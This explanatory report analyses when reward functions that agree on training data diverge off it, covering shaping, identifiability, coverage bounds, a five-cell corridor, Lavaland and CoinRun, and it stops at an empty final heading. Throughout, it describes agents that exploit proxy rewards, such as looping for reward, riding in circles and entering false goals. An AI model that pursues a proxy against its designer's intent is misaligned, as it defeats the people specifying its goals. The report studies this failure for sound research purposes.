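# Reward functions that agree on the training distribution but diverge off it

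## What it means for two rewards to agree on the training distribution

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by giving it numerical rewards for what it does in some environment. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns these rewards. Sometimes a programmer writes it by hand. In other cases, such as chatbot training, people compare pairs of answers and a neural network learns to predict which one they will pick. A reward function learned this way is called a reward model.

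Training covers only some of the situations an agent could meet, so two reward functions can assign the same values to everything that happened in training and quite different values to things that didn't. The training record looks the same under either function, but the agent's behaviour in a new situation can depend on which one it was trained to maximise. This matters most when one is the true reward, which is what the designer wants, and the other is the proxy reward, which the agent optimises in its place.

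### A robot and three places

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each moment the agent is in a state and picks an action, and the environment moves it to a next state, possibly by chance. One such step is a transition (s, a, s′): the state, the action and the next state. The reward function R gives a number to every transition. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions, and its return G is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

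G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

For example, a delivery robot might have three states: dock, shelf and cellar. It starts at the dock, where it can wait, carry its parcel to the shelf, or drive into the cellar. Reaching the shelf or the cellar ends the run. The designer sets the reward at 0 for waiting, 1 for reaching the shelf, and −5 for reaching the cellar, because the cellar floods. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 1 for delivering immediately, 0.9 for waiting one step and then delivering, and 0 for waiting forever.

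Suppose the training log contains only waits and deliveries. Those two transitions make up the visited set, which is the set of transitions that occur in the data or rollouts used for training. Changing the cellar's reward from −5 to +5 leaves every number in the log the same but changes the best policy. Under the −5 reward the robot should deliver at once, and under the +5 reward it should drive into the water. The visited set is a property of the data, not the environment, so if the robot had tried the ramp once during training, the two rewards would have disagreed in the log.

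### Equal values, equal rankings, equal optima

"Agreement on the visited set" can mean at least three things. Two rewards have *equal values* if they assign the same number to each visited transition. They have *equal rankings* if they order the sampled trajectories the same way by return. They have *equal optima* if the same policies achieve the highest expected return under both, considering only policies that never leave the visited set.

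If two reward functions assign the same values, they also give the same rankings and optima, because returns are sums of rewards and expected returns are averages of returns. The converse is false, since doubling every reward changes every nonzero value but preserves the rankings and optima.

Two rewards that rank the sampled trajectories the same way have the same optimal policies if the environment is deterministic and the sample includes every trajectory that can be built from visited transitions. In that case, a policy is optimal exactly when it produces only top-ranked trajectories. Equal rankings may not be enough if the sample is incomplete or the environment is random. Suppose the choice is between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to pay nothing or a prize. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average if the prize is 3, but only 0.75 if the prize is 1.5. The three outcomes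 rank the same way with either prize, but the gamble is the better choice only when the prize is 3.

Two rewards can share an optimum without giving trajectories the same values or the same order. If one reward scores three trajectories 3, 2 and 1 and another scores them 3, 1 and 2, both rank the first trajectory highest but they order the other two differently. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction for policies in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noting that two rewards that order all policies alike share their optimal policies, while two that share their optimal policies may order the rest very differently. This matters because practical training often stops short of the optimum, among policies that the two rewards may order differently.

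### Shaping, scaling and masks

Three ways of altering a reward recur throughout the theory. Potential shaping starts from any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with zero for states that end the run, and adds a difference to each reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel along a trajectory because the amount added for entering a state is subtracted on the next step for leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends solely on the starting state. For the robot, let Φ be 2 at the dock and 0 elsewhere.

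| Transition | Minus-five reward | Plus-five reward | Minus-five reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the dock | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Dock to shelf | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dock to cellar | −5 | +5 | −7 |

After shaping, delivering at once returns −1, waiting one step first returns −0.2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.1, and waiting forever returns −2. Each return has dropped by exactly 2. A delivery now has a negative reward, but the best policy is still to deliver at once. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The advantage function, which scores an action by how much better it is than the policy's average, is a shaped reward in this sense after averaging over next states.

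Shaping can reorder trajectories that start in different states because it shifts their returns by different amounts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves for the infinite-horizon case that shaping preserves the order of trajectory distributions if and only if they share a distribution of starting states.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. A mask changes the reward in any way on a specified set of transitions and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. The plus-five reward is a mask of the minus-five reward, where the set contains only the step into the cellar.

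A check that compares reward values on training data will flag shaping, which changes nearly every reward in the training log but does no harm to the optimal policy. The same check will miss a mask of the unvisited transitions, because the mask changes none of the logged rewards, even though it can make the optimal policy disastrous.

### What comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) treats a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to the data it would generate. Two rewards belong to the same group if f gives the same output for both. These groups divide the space of reward functions into what is called the *invariance partition* of f. A learner that fits the data perfectly ends up with a reward in the same group as the true one, but the data give no reason to favour one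 member of that group over another.

The intended use of the learned reward also partitions reward functions into groups. If the aim is to compute an optimal policy, rewards with the same optimal policies form a group. The ambiguity in the data is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also belong to the same group for the intended use. Otherwise, the learner can fit the data perfectly and still get the task wrong.

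For comparisons the standard model assumes a labeller who makes mistakes, and makes more of them when two trajectories are close in return. The probability of choosing trajectory ξ₂ over ξ₁ is

exp(βG(ξ₂)) / [exp(βG(ξ₁)) + exp(βG(ξ₂))]

where β measures how reliable the labeller is. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, each beginning in a possible starting state, fix the reward up to two changes. One is potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state. The other is a mask of the unreachable transitions, meaning those that no trajectory from a starting state can contain.

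The log-odds of choosing ξ₂ over ξ₁ are β[G(ξ₂) − G(ξ₁)]. If labellers compare every pair infinitely often, the frequencies of their choices give these odds exactly, and with β known, the odds give every difference in return. Only a constant added to all the returns remains unknown, and the two changes just named are exactly those that add such a constant.

The labeller's mistakes help identify the reward, because a labeller who never errs reveals only the order of the trajectories. The comparisons then also leave the reward's positive scale undetermined, and possibly more, since Skalse and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the ambiguity in that case. They also find that noiseless comparisons are not always enough to compute an optimal policy when the environment involves chance, as the gamble above illustrates.

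Comparing short clips gives more information about the reward than comparing whole runs. Shaping changes a clip's return by an amount that depends on where the clip ends, so comparisons between clips can detect it. Noisy comparisons of all possible clips determine the reward for every transition except those that are physically impossible.

Reward models for chatbots are the one-step case, where the state is the prompt and the whole response is a single action. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that pairwise preferences under the standard model determine the reward up to an additive constant. When labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, this constant can differ between prompts. The paper adds further labels to recover the reward's mean and spread, but its guarantee holds only on the support of the prompt–response distribution, meaning for responses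 that can appear in the data.

### Finite data frees everything never sampled

All of this assumes unlimited data, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The step to finite data is not in their paper, and this report's argument for it is original but elementary.

Suppose labellers have compared n pairs of trajectories. Fitting a reward means choosing R to maximise the product of the n choice probabilities. R enters that product only through the returns of the sampled trajectories, and each return contains only the rewards of its own transitions. Changing the reward of an unvisited transition from −5 to +5 leaves the product unchanged. A finite data set therefore leaves free a mask of all unvisited transitions, meaning that their rewards can take any values. These can include transitions that the agent could reach on its first move. Unlike the rewards of unreachable transitions,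 the rewards of reachable ones can determine what the agent does.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) likewise treats each comparison or demonstration as a constraint on the reward. The remaining candidates are the rewards that satisfy every constraint. More feedback can shrink this set, but even a million comparisons between waits and deliveries constrain only those two transitions and leave the cellar's reward unconstrained.

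A reward model will still produce a score for the cellar. It uses the same weights for all inputs, so what it learned about shelves affects its score for ramps, and that score may even be sensible. But the score depends on the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure, because the comparisons don't determine it. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that when a learned reward is used in an environment with very different reachable states, the result will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others.

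### What an optimal expert reveals by staying away

Demonstrations differ from comparisons in one useful respect: they carry information about actions that nobody took. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and the simplest version assumes that the expert is optimal. Let the expert drive the robot from the dock to the shelf every time. Had the cellar been worth more than the shelf, an optimal expert would have gone there. So the cellar's reward must lie below 1. Values of −5, 0.99 and −1,000 all fit the demonstrations, and +5 does not. (A value of exactly 1 would fit only if the expert sometimes ignored an equally good option, which the theorem rules out.)

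Skalse and colleagues state the general condition as follows. A candidate reward R′ fits the demonstrations if some function Ψ, giving a number to each state, satisfies

average over s′ of [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal. Ψ does the work of a value function: it is the return that the agent can expect from each state onwards. In the states the expert visited, the optimal actions must be the expert's own. In all other states they can be anything. The reward in the unvisited region is thus effectively free, except that the steps leading into it must offset whatever lies beyond, so that leaving the visited set never becomes optimal.

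Suppose the run continued after the agent reached the cellar, where a switch was worth 100 on the next step. A candidate reward can include this switch if its penalty for driving down the ramp is large enough. A reward of −200 for the ramp is sufficient, since −200 + 0.9 × 100 = −110, far below 1. An agent that is optimal for this candidate and starts at the dock will stay upstairs and appear to behave correctly. If the same agent starts in the cellar, it will go for the switch. The demonstrations guard against the agent leaving the visited set, but they don't guide its behavior once it is outside.

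They also protect only to the extent that the demonstrations are optimal, and human demonstrations rarely are. An expert who never noticed the ramp would produce the same record as one who knew about the flood.

A common alternative assumes an expert who favours better actions but takes every action with some probability. Given unlimited data, such an expert eventually visits everything reachable. The distribution of expert trajectories then determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes in places the expert has zero probability of reaching. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this theorem from finite to continuous state and action spaces. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that rewards for state–action pairs remain open to shaping "regardless of how rich the data is". More data does reduce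 the ambiguity from unvisited places, but a finite sample will miss much of what the expert does only rarely.

### One environment or every environment

Very different reward functions can be equivalent when the environment is fixed, as it has been so far. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

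Redistributing reward among the possible next states while preserving its average is harmless until the transition probabilities change. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of −1,000 and 1,002. If the probability of the first state rises to 51%, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages about −19. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem for shaping. A shaping term built for γ₁ but used at γ₂ adds an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), which can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be.

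Skalse and Abate prove general versions of both points. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees a small loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. If the data cannot rule out the outcome-shifting change, then under any different dynamics, however slight the difference, some rewards that fit the data are at distance 1 from each other. The same holds when the discount changes if the data cannot rule out shaping, provided that actions affect what happens next. These are worst-case results, and they do not show that a learning algorithm would tend to find such rewards.

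Under a much stricter definition, two rewards are equivalent only if they lead to the same optimal policies in *every* environment. Amin and Singh (2016) use this definition in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for rewards that depend only on the state, letting the actions, dynamics and discount all vary. Two such rewards are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, but neither is equivalent to 1, 2, 4 and 3. Potential shaping is not allowed here because a shaping term generally depends on two states and on the discount. If rewards were defined on whole transitions and the discount were fixed, shaping would still produce an equivalent reward.

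Their example is an agent in a grid of squares with walls, which always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding. Perhaps a second square y gives a smaller reward, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. No observation in that one maze can separate these explanations. Moving the walls can. One new maze reveals that y is rewarding, and another reveals that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. An experimenter who can set the dynamics at will needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. (One exception remains: an agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way at all, so no behaviour rules out a constant reward.)

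*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a follow-up, adds a known reward for each task to the unknown one. This also fixes the scale of the unknown reward, since doubling it would change how the agent trades it off against the known one, and leaves only the additive constant undetermined.

Training data usually come from one environment, or a narrow family of them, that has been only partly explored. Such data lack the variety needed to tell the candidate reward functions apart.

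### The coverage ratio

The discussion so far has treated transitions as either visited or not. In practice, a policy may visit some transitions rarely, and a reward model may be slightly wrong about a transition rather than completely unconstrained on it. A simple bound covers these intermediate cases.

Consider a one-step problem, such as answering a fixed prompt. Let r* be the true reward of an answer y and r̂ the proxy reward. The reference policy π_ref is the policy whose behaviour supplied the data, and ε is the average of |r̂(y) − r*(y)| over its answers. A new policy π has a *coverage ratio* C, the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) over all answers y: the largest factor by which π raises the probability of anything. The average error that π meets is then

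Σ π(y) |r̂(y) − r*(y)|
= Σ π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y)] · |r̂(y) − r*(y)|
≤ C · Σ π_ref(y) |r̂(y) − r*(y)| = C · ε

The expected proxy reward and expected true reward of π differ by at most this average error, and therefore by at most Cε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1 for a policy that raises no answer's probability more than tenfold. At a hundredfold the bound is 1, which is uninformative because rewards on this scale can't differ by more than 1 anyway. Optimising a policy for proxy reward tends to raise C, which allows overoptimisation, where true reward stalls or falls as proxy reward rises.

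The bound also limits regret, the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one. If π has the highest expected proxy reward, its regret is at most ε times the sum of its own coverage ratio and that of the best policy. The first term bounds how much the proxy can overrate π, and the second bounds how much it can underrate the best policy.

The same argument applies to multi-step problems, with a whole trajectory in place of an answer, but the probability ratios of the individual steps multiply. If a policy makes each of 100 successive actions 1.1 times as likely, it makes the whole trajectory nearly 14,000 times as likely.

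*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the reward model's error as a mean square and replaces the largest ratio with the average ratio under the new policy, called coverage, which can be far smaller. The error under the new policy then grows with the square root of the product of coverage and mean squared error. The paper also proves that no method of choosing answers can avoid this dependence on coverage in general. For any method that uses samples from the reference policy and an imperfect reward model, there is a true reward on which it falls short of some comparison policy by at least a quarter of that square root.

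The robot example shows that the bound allows a large error even when ε is small. The plus-five and minus-five rewards differ only in the cellar, by 10. If the task is a single move and the reference policy enters the cellar once in 1,000 moves, ε is 0.01, which would pass for excellent agreement. A policy that always enters the cellar has a coverage ratio of 1,000, so the bound on its error is 10, which is also its actual error. An evaluator who checks 500 of the reference policy's moves has about a 61% chance of seeing no cellar visit and measuring an error of zero.

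If the reference policy never enters the cellar, ε is zero and so is the ratio's denominator. The bound is then undefined, and the cellar's reward could be anything.

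## A five-cell corridor: rewarding the step and rewarding the place reached

A reward can score the place an agent reaches or the step it takes to get there. In a small enough world, we can write out both kinds of reward in full, check that they agree, and then see what happens when we change the world.

The corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 1 and can move left or right. Moving left in cell 1 keeps it there. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. This reward is outcome-scored because it depends only on the cell the agent reaches.

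The optimal value V*(s) is the highest return available from cell s. It is 1 in cell 4, where the next move earns the reward, and each extra step away from the goal multiplies it by 0.9. The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in cell s and acting optimally afterwards. Moving left from cell 3, for example, leads to cell 2, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The optimal advantage A*(s, a) is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which measures how much return the agent loses by taking action a instead of the best one. For this move, it is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171.

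| Cell | Optimal value | Q-value of right | Q-value of left | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | 0 | −0.0729 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.6561 | 0 | −0.1539 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.19 |

A designer could use the last two columns as the reward. This would be an action-scored signal, which scores each step as the agent takes it, without any observation of what follows.

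### The advantages are a shaped version of the outcome reward

When an action always leads to the same next cell, its Q-value is the reward plus the discounted value of that cell. The advantage is therefore

A*(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

This is potential shaping with the optimal value as the potential Φ. The shaped reward for moving left from cell 4 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. For the step into the goal, it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, where the middle term is 0 because a finished run has no further value.

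As in the robot example, shaping lowers every return from the start by the same amount, here 0.729, so going right everywhere is the best policy under either reward.

The advantages do make that policy easier to find. An agent trained on the outcome reward has to reach cell 5 by chance before it learns anything, whereas the advantages penalise a wrong move at once. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found that across 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning, a standard training method, learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward, even when the advantages were only estimates.

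### A short cut and a false goal

Suppose someone adds a shortcut from cell 2 to cell 5. Under the outcome reward, the shortcut is worth 1 and the old route from cell 2 is worth 0.81, so the agent takes the shortcut.

A learned table of advantages has eight entries, but none for the short cut. If the designer sets the missing entry to 0, the short cut and the old route both return 0, and the agent is indifferent between them. If the designer sets it to the average advantage for left, about −0.147, the agent walks past the short cut.

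Now suppose we remove the short cut and put a false goal next to cell 1. Entering it ends the run and has a true reward of 0, but the outcome scorer gives it 1, as if it were the real goal. An agent using this scorer enters the false goal, because 1 is more than the 0.729 available from walking to cell 5. An agent using the table filled with −0.147 walks to the real goal instead.

| Reward used | Short cut against old route | False goal against old route |
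|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 against 0.81: takes it | 1 against 0.729: goes in |
| Advantages, gaps filled with 0 | 0 against 0: indifferent | 0 against 0: indifferent |
| Advantages, gaps filled with −0.147 | −0.147 against 0: refuses | −0.147 against 0: refuses |
| Advantages, gaps filled by the shaping formula | 0.19 against 0: takes it | 0.271 against 0: goes in |

In the third row, the agent refuses the false goal and the short cut because both are missing from the table and the default is below 0. Refusing the false goal therefore doesn't show good judgement. With any default above 0 the agent would accept both, so no single default gets both cases right.

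The last row applies the shaping formula to the new transitions. The short cut scores 1 + 0 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the false goal scores 1 + 0 − 0.729 = 0.271. These are exactly the margins by which each beats the old route under the outcome reward, so the two rewards are equivalent again, and the agent makes the same mistake with either. The designer doesn't need to recompute the values, even though the short cut raises the true value of cell 2 to 1, because shaping preserves the optimal policies for any potential, including one based on out-of-date values.

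The shaping theorem concerns functions that have a value on every transition, but the data fix only some of those values. The eight entries in the table fit the shaping formula, but they also fit many other rules. As with the robot's cellar, a learned score for the short cut could differ from the correct value, 0.19, and still fit the data.

The outcome scorer also has to extrapolate, but from a different visited set. It scores the short cut correctly because it scores only places, and the short cut is a new step to a familiar place. Training did not determine the false goal's score under either signal, because the false goal is a new place.

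### Why Q-values fail as a reward

Q-values rank the actions in each cell as advantages do, because the two differ by V*(s), which is the same for every action in the cell. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action in each cell therefore does equally well with either, but an agent that maximises the discounted sum of scores does not.

With the Q-values as the reward, an agent in cell 4 gets 1 for moving right, which ends the run. If it moves left instead, it gets 0.81, then 0.9 for moving right from cell 3 back to cell 4. Each round trip is worth 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 when it begins, and each counts for 0.81 times as much as the one before. Moving back and forth forever therefore returns 1.62 / (1 − 0.81), or about 8.53, compared with 1 for finishing, so the agent never reaches the goal.

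A Q-value includes all the reward still to come, so adding Q-values counts the same reward many times. Even on the direct route from cell 1, each of the four moves contributes 0.729 after discounting, which makes a total of 2.916 when the goal is worth only 0.729. Advantages avoid this by subtracting the value of the cell that the agent is leaving.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward design to added rewards that don't come from a potential. Klassen (2016) describes a case in lecture slides on that paper, which share its title. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and gave it extra reward for heading towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles.

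Q-values can fail as a step reward even without loops. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study runs that have a fixed length and never revisit a state. They prove that any policy's advantages can serve as a step reward, but that training on Q-values can produce a policy whose total reward, which lies between 0 and 1, is at least 1/3 below the best policy's.

This can happen in a two-step choice without discounting. Route A gives a reward of 1 on the first step and nothing on the second. Route B gives nothing on the first and 0.6 on the second. The Q-values along A are 1 and 0, for a sum of 1. Along B they are 0.6 and 0.6, for a sum of 1.2. The agent chooses B and receives 0.4 less reward than it would have on A, because the sum counts a late reward more often than an early one.

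### Is the reward the part that transfers?

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave methods for inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. Their reason was that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ..." (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). Lazzati and Metelli still describe transferability as the main strength of reward learning, though they qualify this with "ideally".

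The corridor only partly supports the claim. A copied policy of always going right misses the short cut, while an agent that optimises the outcome reward afresh finds it. But the table of advantages is also a reward function, and with a negative default it leads to the same behaviour as the copied policy, so learning a reward doesn't help if the reward only encodes the old policy.

The outcome reward's errors also carry over to the new situation. The agent that optimises again walks into the false goal, while the copied policy walks past it. A reward transfers well only if it is correct in the new situation, and the training data can't show whether it is.

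Ng and Russell knew that many rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem they call degeneracy. They suggested two ways to choose among the candidates: favour a large gap between the best action and the next best, and favour small rewards. Neither picks out the outcome reward in the corridor if the candidates include rewards for individual actions. Shaping leaves the gaps between Q-values unchanged, so the outcome reward and the advantages tie on the first criterion. The second favours the advantages, because the absolute values in the advantage table add up to about 0.588 and those in the outcome reward add up to 1. However, Ng and Russell's method considers only rewards that depend on the state alone, which excludes the advantages.

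### Rewards that depend only on the state

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argue for making that restriction deliberately. They are concerned with rewards learned under one set of dynamics and used under another.

Suppose someone swaps the controls, so that pressing left moves the agent right and vice versa. The advantage table still gives 0 for pressing right and a penalty for pressing left, so the agent keeps pressing right and never leaves cell 1. An agent trained on the outcome reward after the swap learns to press left and earns 0.729.

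The table fails because it scores actions, and the actions now lead to different places. Skalse and colleagues point out that in a deterministic world, a reward on states and actions can incorporate any potential shaping, since the action taken in a state determines the next state. Limiting the reward to states rules out most of this shaping, though not always all of it.

Fu and colleagues' method trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

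exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)]

where π is the agent's policy and f is a learned score. Once the agent matches the expert, the best estimate is one half, so exp f must equal π. The score f is then the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For an expert who favours better actions but sometimes takes others, this is a form of the advantage. Fu and colleagues call it a valid reward but a "heavily entangled" one, because it depends on what was optimal in the training environment.

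Their remedy is to build the shaping formula into the score:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g scores the state, and h accounts for the shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward and h recovers the optimal value, each up to a constant. The designer then keeps g and discards h.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls a learned reward "disentangled" if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics considered. The paper proves that when the true reward depends only on the state and the training environment is sufficiently connected, a learned state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy is disentangled for all dynamics. It also proves that any reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

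The connectedness condition links two states if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and it requires chains of these links to join every state to every other. In the corridor, cell 2 links cells 1 and 3, cell 3 links cells 2 and 4, and cell 4 links cells 3 and 5. These links alone would leave the odd and even cells in separate groups. Only cell 1 joins the two groups, because the agent can stay there or move to cell 2, which links cells 1 and 2.

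Without the staying move, a learner could add 0.9 to the reward for acting in cells 1 and 3 and subtract 1 for acting in cells 2 and 4. These changes cancel on every route from the start to the goal, so they don't affect the agent's behaviour. If someone then restores the staying move, the agent can collect 0.9 in cell 1 forever, for a return of 9, compared with 0.729 for reaching the goal.

The theorem also assumes that the learned reward reproduces the action probabilities of an expert who sometimes errs. These probabilities show how much better one action is than another. The actions of an expert who always goes right show much less. For example, with a state-only reward that gives 1 for entering cell 5 and 0.2 for entering cell 2 or 4, going right is still best in every cell. But if a short cut opens from cell 1 to the goal, the agent doesn't take it, because the short cut is worth 1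 and the old route is worth 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.729 = 1.091. Under the true reward, the short cut is also worth 1, but the old route is worth only 0.729.

Even with the right kind of expert, "all dynamics" means only all ways of moving between the same states. That covers the short cut and the swapped controls but not the false goal, because it is a new state. A state-only reward also can't represent a task where the actions themselves matter, such as one where turning left uses more fuel.

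Fu and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state. The state-only version recovered that reward and gave an optimal policy when they changed the transition probabilities. The version that scored states and actions learned a shaped advantage, and its policy was only slightly better than random under the new probabilities. In a second test, they moved a wall in a small maze. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. Agents trained on state–action rewards kept trying the old route, which the wall now blocked. Like the swapped controls, both tests changed how the agent could move but not the goal.

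### When people's preferences produce advantages

Knox and colleagues describe another way to end up with advantages instead of rewards. The usual model of comparisons assumes that people compare clips by total reward. Suppose the agent moves from cell 1 to cell 3 in one clip, and from cell 3 back to cell 1 in another. Both clips contain zero reward, so the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either, but a person would surely prefer the first.

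Knox and colleagues propose that people compare clips by how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. By this measure, the first clip scores 0 and the second scores −0.171 − 0.1539 = −0.3249. If people judge this way and a developer fits the usual model to their choices, the learned "reward" is an estimate of the advantage.

The mix-up does no harm when the advantages are exact. The highest score in every state is 0, so the best possible return is 0, and an agent achieves it by taking only actions that score 0. This holds for any discount factor.

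Estimated advantages are riskier. When the clips have equal length, adding a constant c to every entry changes no comparison, so the data don't determine c. In the corridor, finishing from cell 4 then returns c, and shuttling between cells 4 and 3 forever returns 10c − 1. If c is above 1/9, the agent never finishes. If the designer uses the same table without discounting, the threshold falls to 0.0729, the penalty for staying in cell 1, because repeating any loop with a positive total then gives an unlimited return. A negative constant pushes the agent to end the run, which is harmless here but would do damage in a task where continuing is better.

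Fu and colleagues' result has the same weak point. They treat an additive constant as harmless, which is true if runs never end or the agent keeps receiving the constant afterward. In the corridor, adding more than 1/9 to the outcome reward for every move would also stop the agent from finishing.

Knox and colleagues tested the effect of loops in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds, using computer-generated preferences. They compared an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated advantage to one that treats these advantage estimates as rewards and maximises their sum. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. The researchers had predicted which agent would do better based on whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task should end. Their prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and both agents were close to optimal in the other two.

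One partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of a run, with zero reward for every further step. This moved the highest score in each state closer to 0 but not all the way. Knox and colleagues prefer to skip the summing and pick the action with the highest estimated advantage. In the corridor that would make the constant irrelevant, but the choice at the short cut would still depend on how the designer fills the gap. Their experiments don't test this, because they used each learned table in the same grid world the preferences came from.

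They also apply the idea to chatbots. Developers commonly train a chatbot to choose each response as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This ignores everything that follows if the reward model's scores are rewards for single responses, but it is correct if the scores are advantages, which already take the rest of the conversation into account. The training code is the same in both cases. But advantages depend on how users tended to reply when people gave their ratings, so they can mislead if users begin to reply differently, just as the corridor's table can after someone swaps the controls.

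## Lavaland and CoinRun: features that training never varied

The corridor was small enough to list every step that training left out. Gaps are harder to see in larger worlds, where training can include thousands of different situations and still keep one feature the same in all of them. Lavaland, a grid world for a simulated robot, had no lava in its training maps. CoinRun, a video game, always put its coin at the right-hand end during training. In both cases, another reward fitted the training data as well as the designer's reward did. Lavaland's designer wrote a reward that was wrong about lava, whereas CoinRun's reward was correct but the agent learned behaviour that fitted the other reward.

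### A designer who forgot about lava

Lavaland comes from *Inverse Reward Design* by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017). An engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to meet only dirt, grass and the target, so she tests her reward on maps made of those. The robot then meets lava, which Alice would want it to avoid, but her reward has no penalty for it, so the robot drives straight through.

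The reward for a trajectory ξ in this setting is a weighted sum w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists feature counts, such as the number of dirt cells the trajectory crosses, and w lists the weight of each feature. The lava count is always 0 in the training maps, so the lava weight never affects the reward there. Two reward functions that differ only in this weight therefore disagree only on lava cells.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and only as evidence about the maps she had in mind. They start with a model of how she chose it. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights she wrote down, and φ̃(w̃) the average feature counts that result when the robot optimises w̃ in the training maps. The model assumes that

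P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃(w̃))

Alice is therefore more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces *in training* is good by her true standards. The number β measures how reliably she chooses such a reward.

Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that a candidate w is the true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃(w̃)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's prior belief. Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ̃(v)) over every reward v that Alice could have written, so that a candidate doesn't look likely merely because it scores all behaviour highly.

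Every φ̃ in these formulas has a lava count of 0, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). If that weight is independent of the others in the prior, reading Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. Even an explicit 0 for lava in her reward wouldn't be evidence that lava is harmless, because −5 or +5 would have produced the same behaviour in her tests.

Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of those rewards. For the second, they ran inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces in training.

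### Planning for the worst candidate

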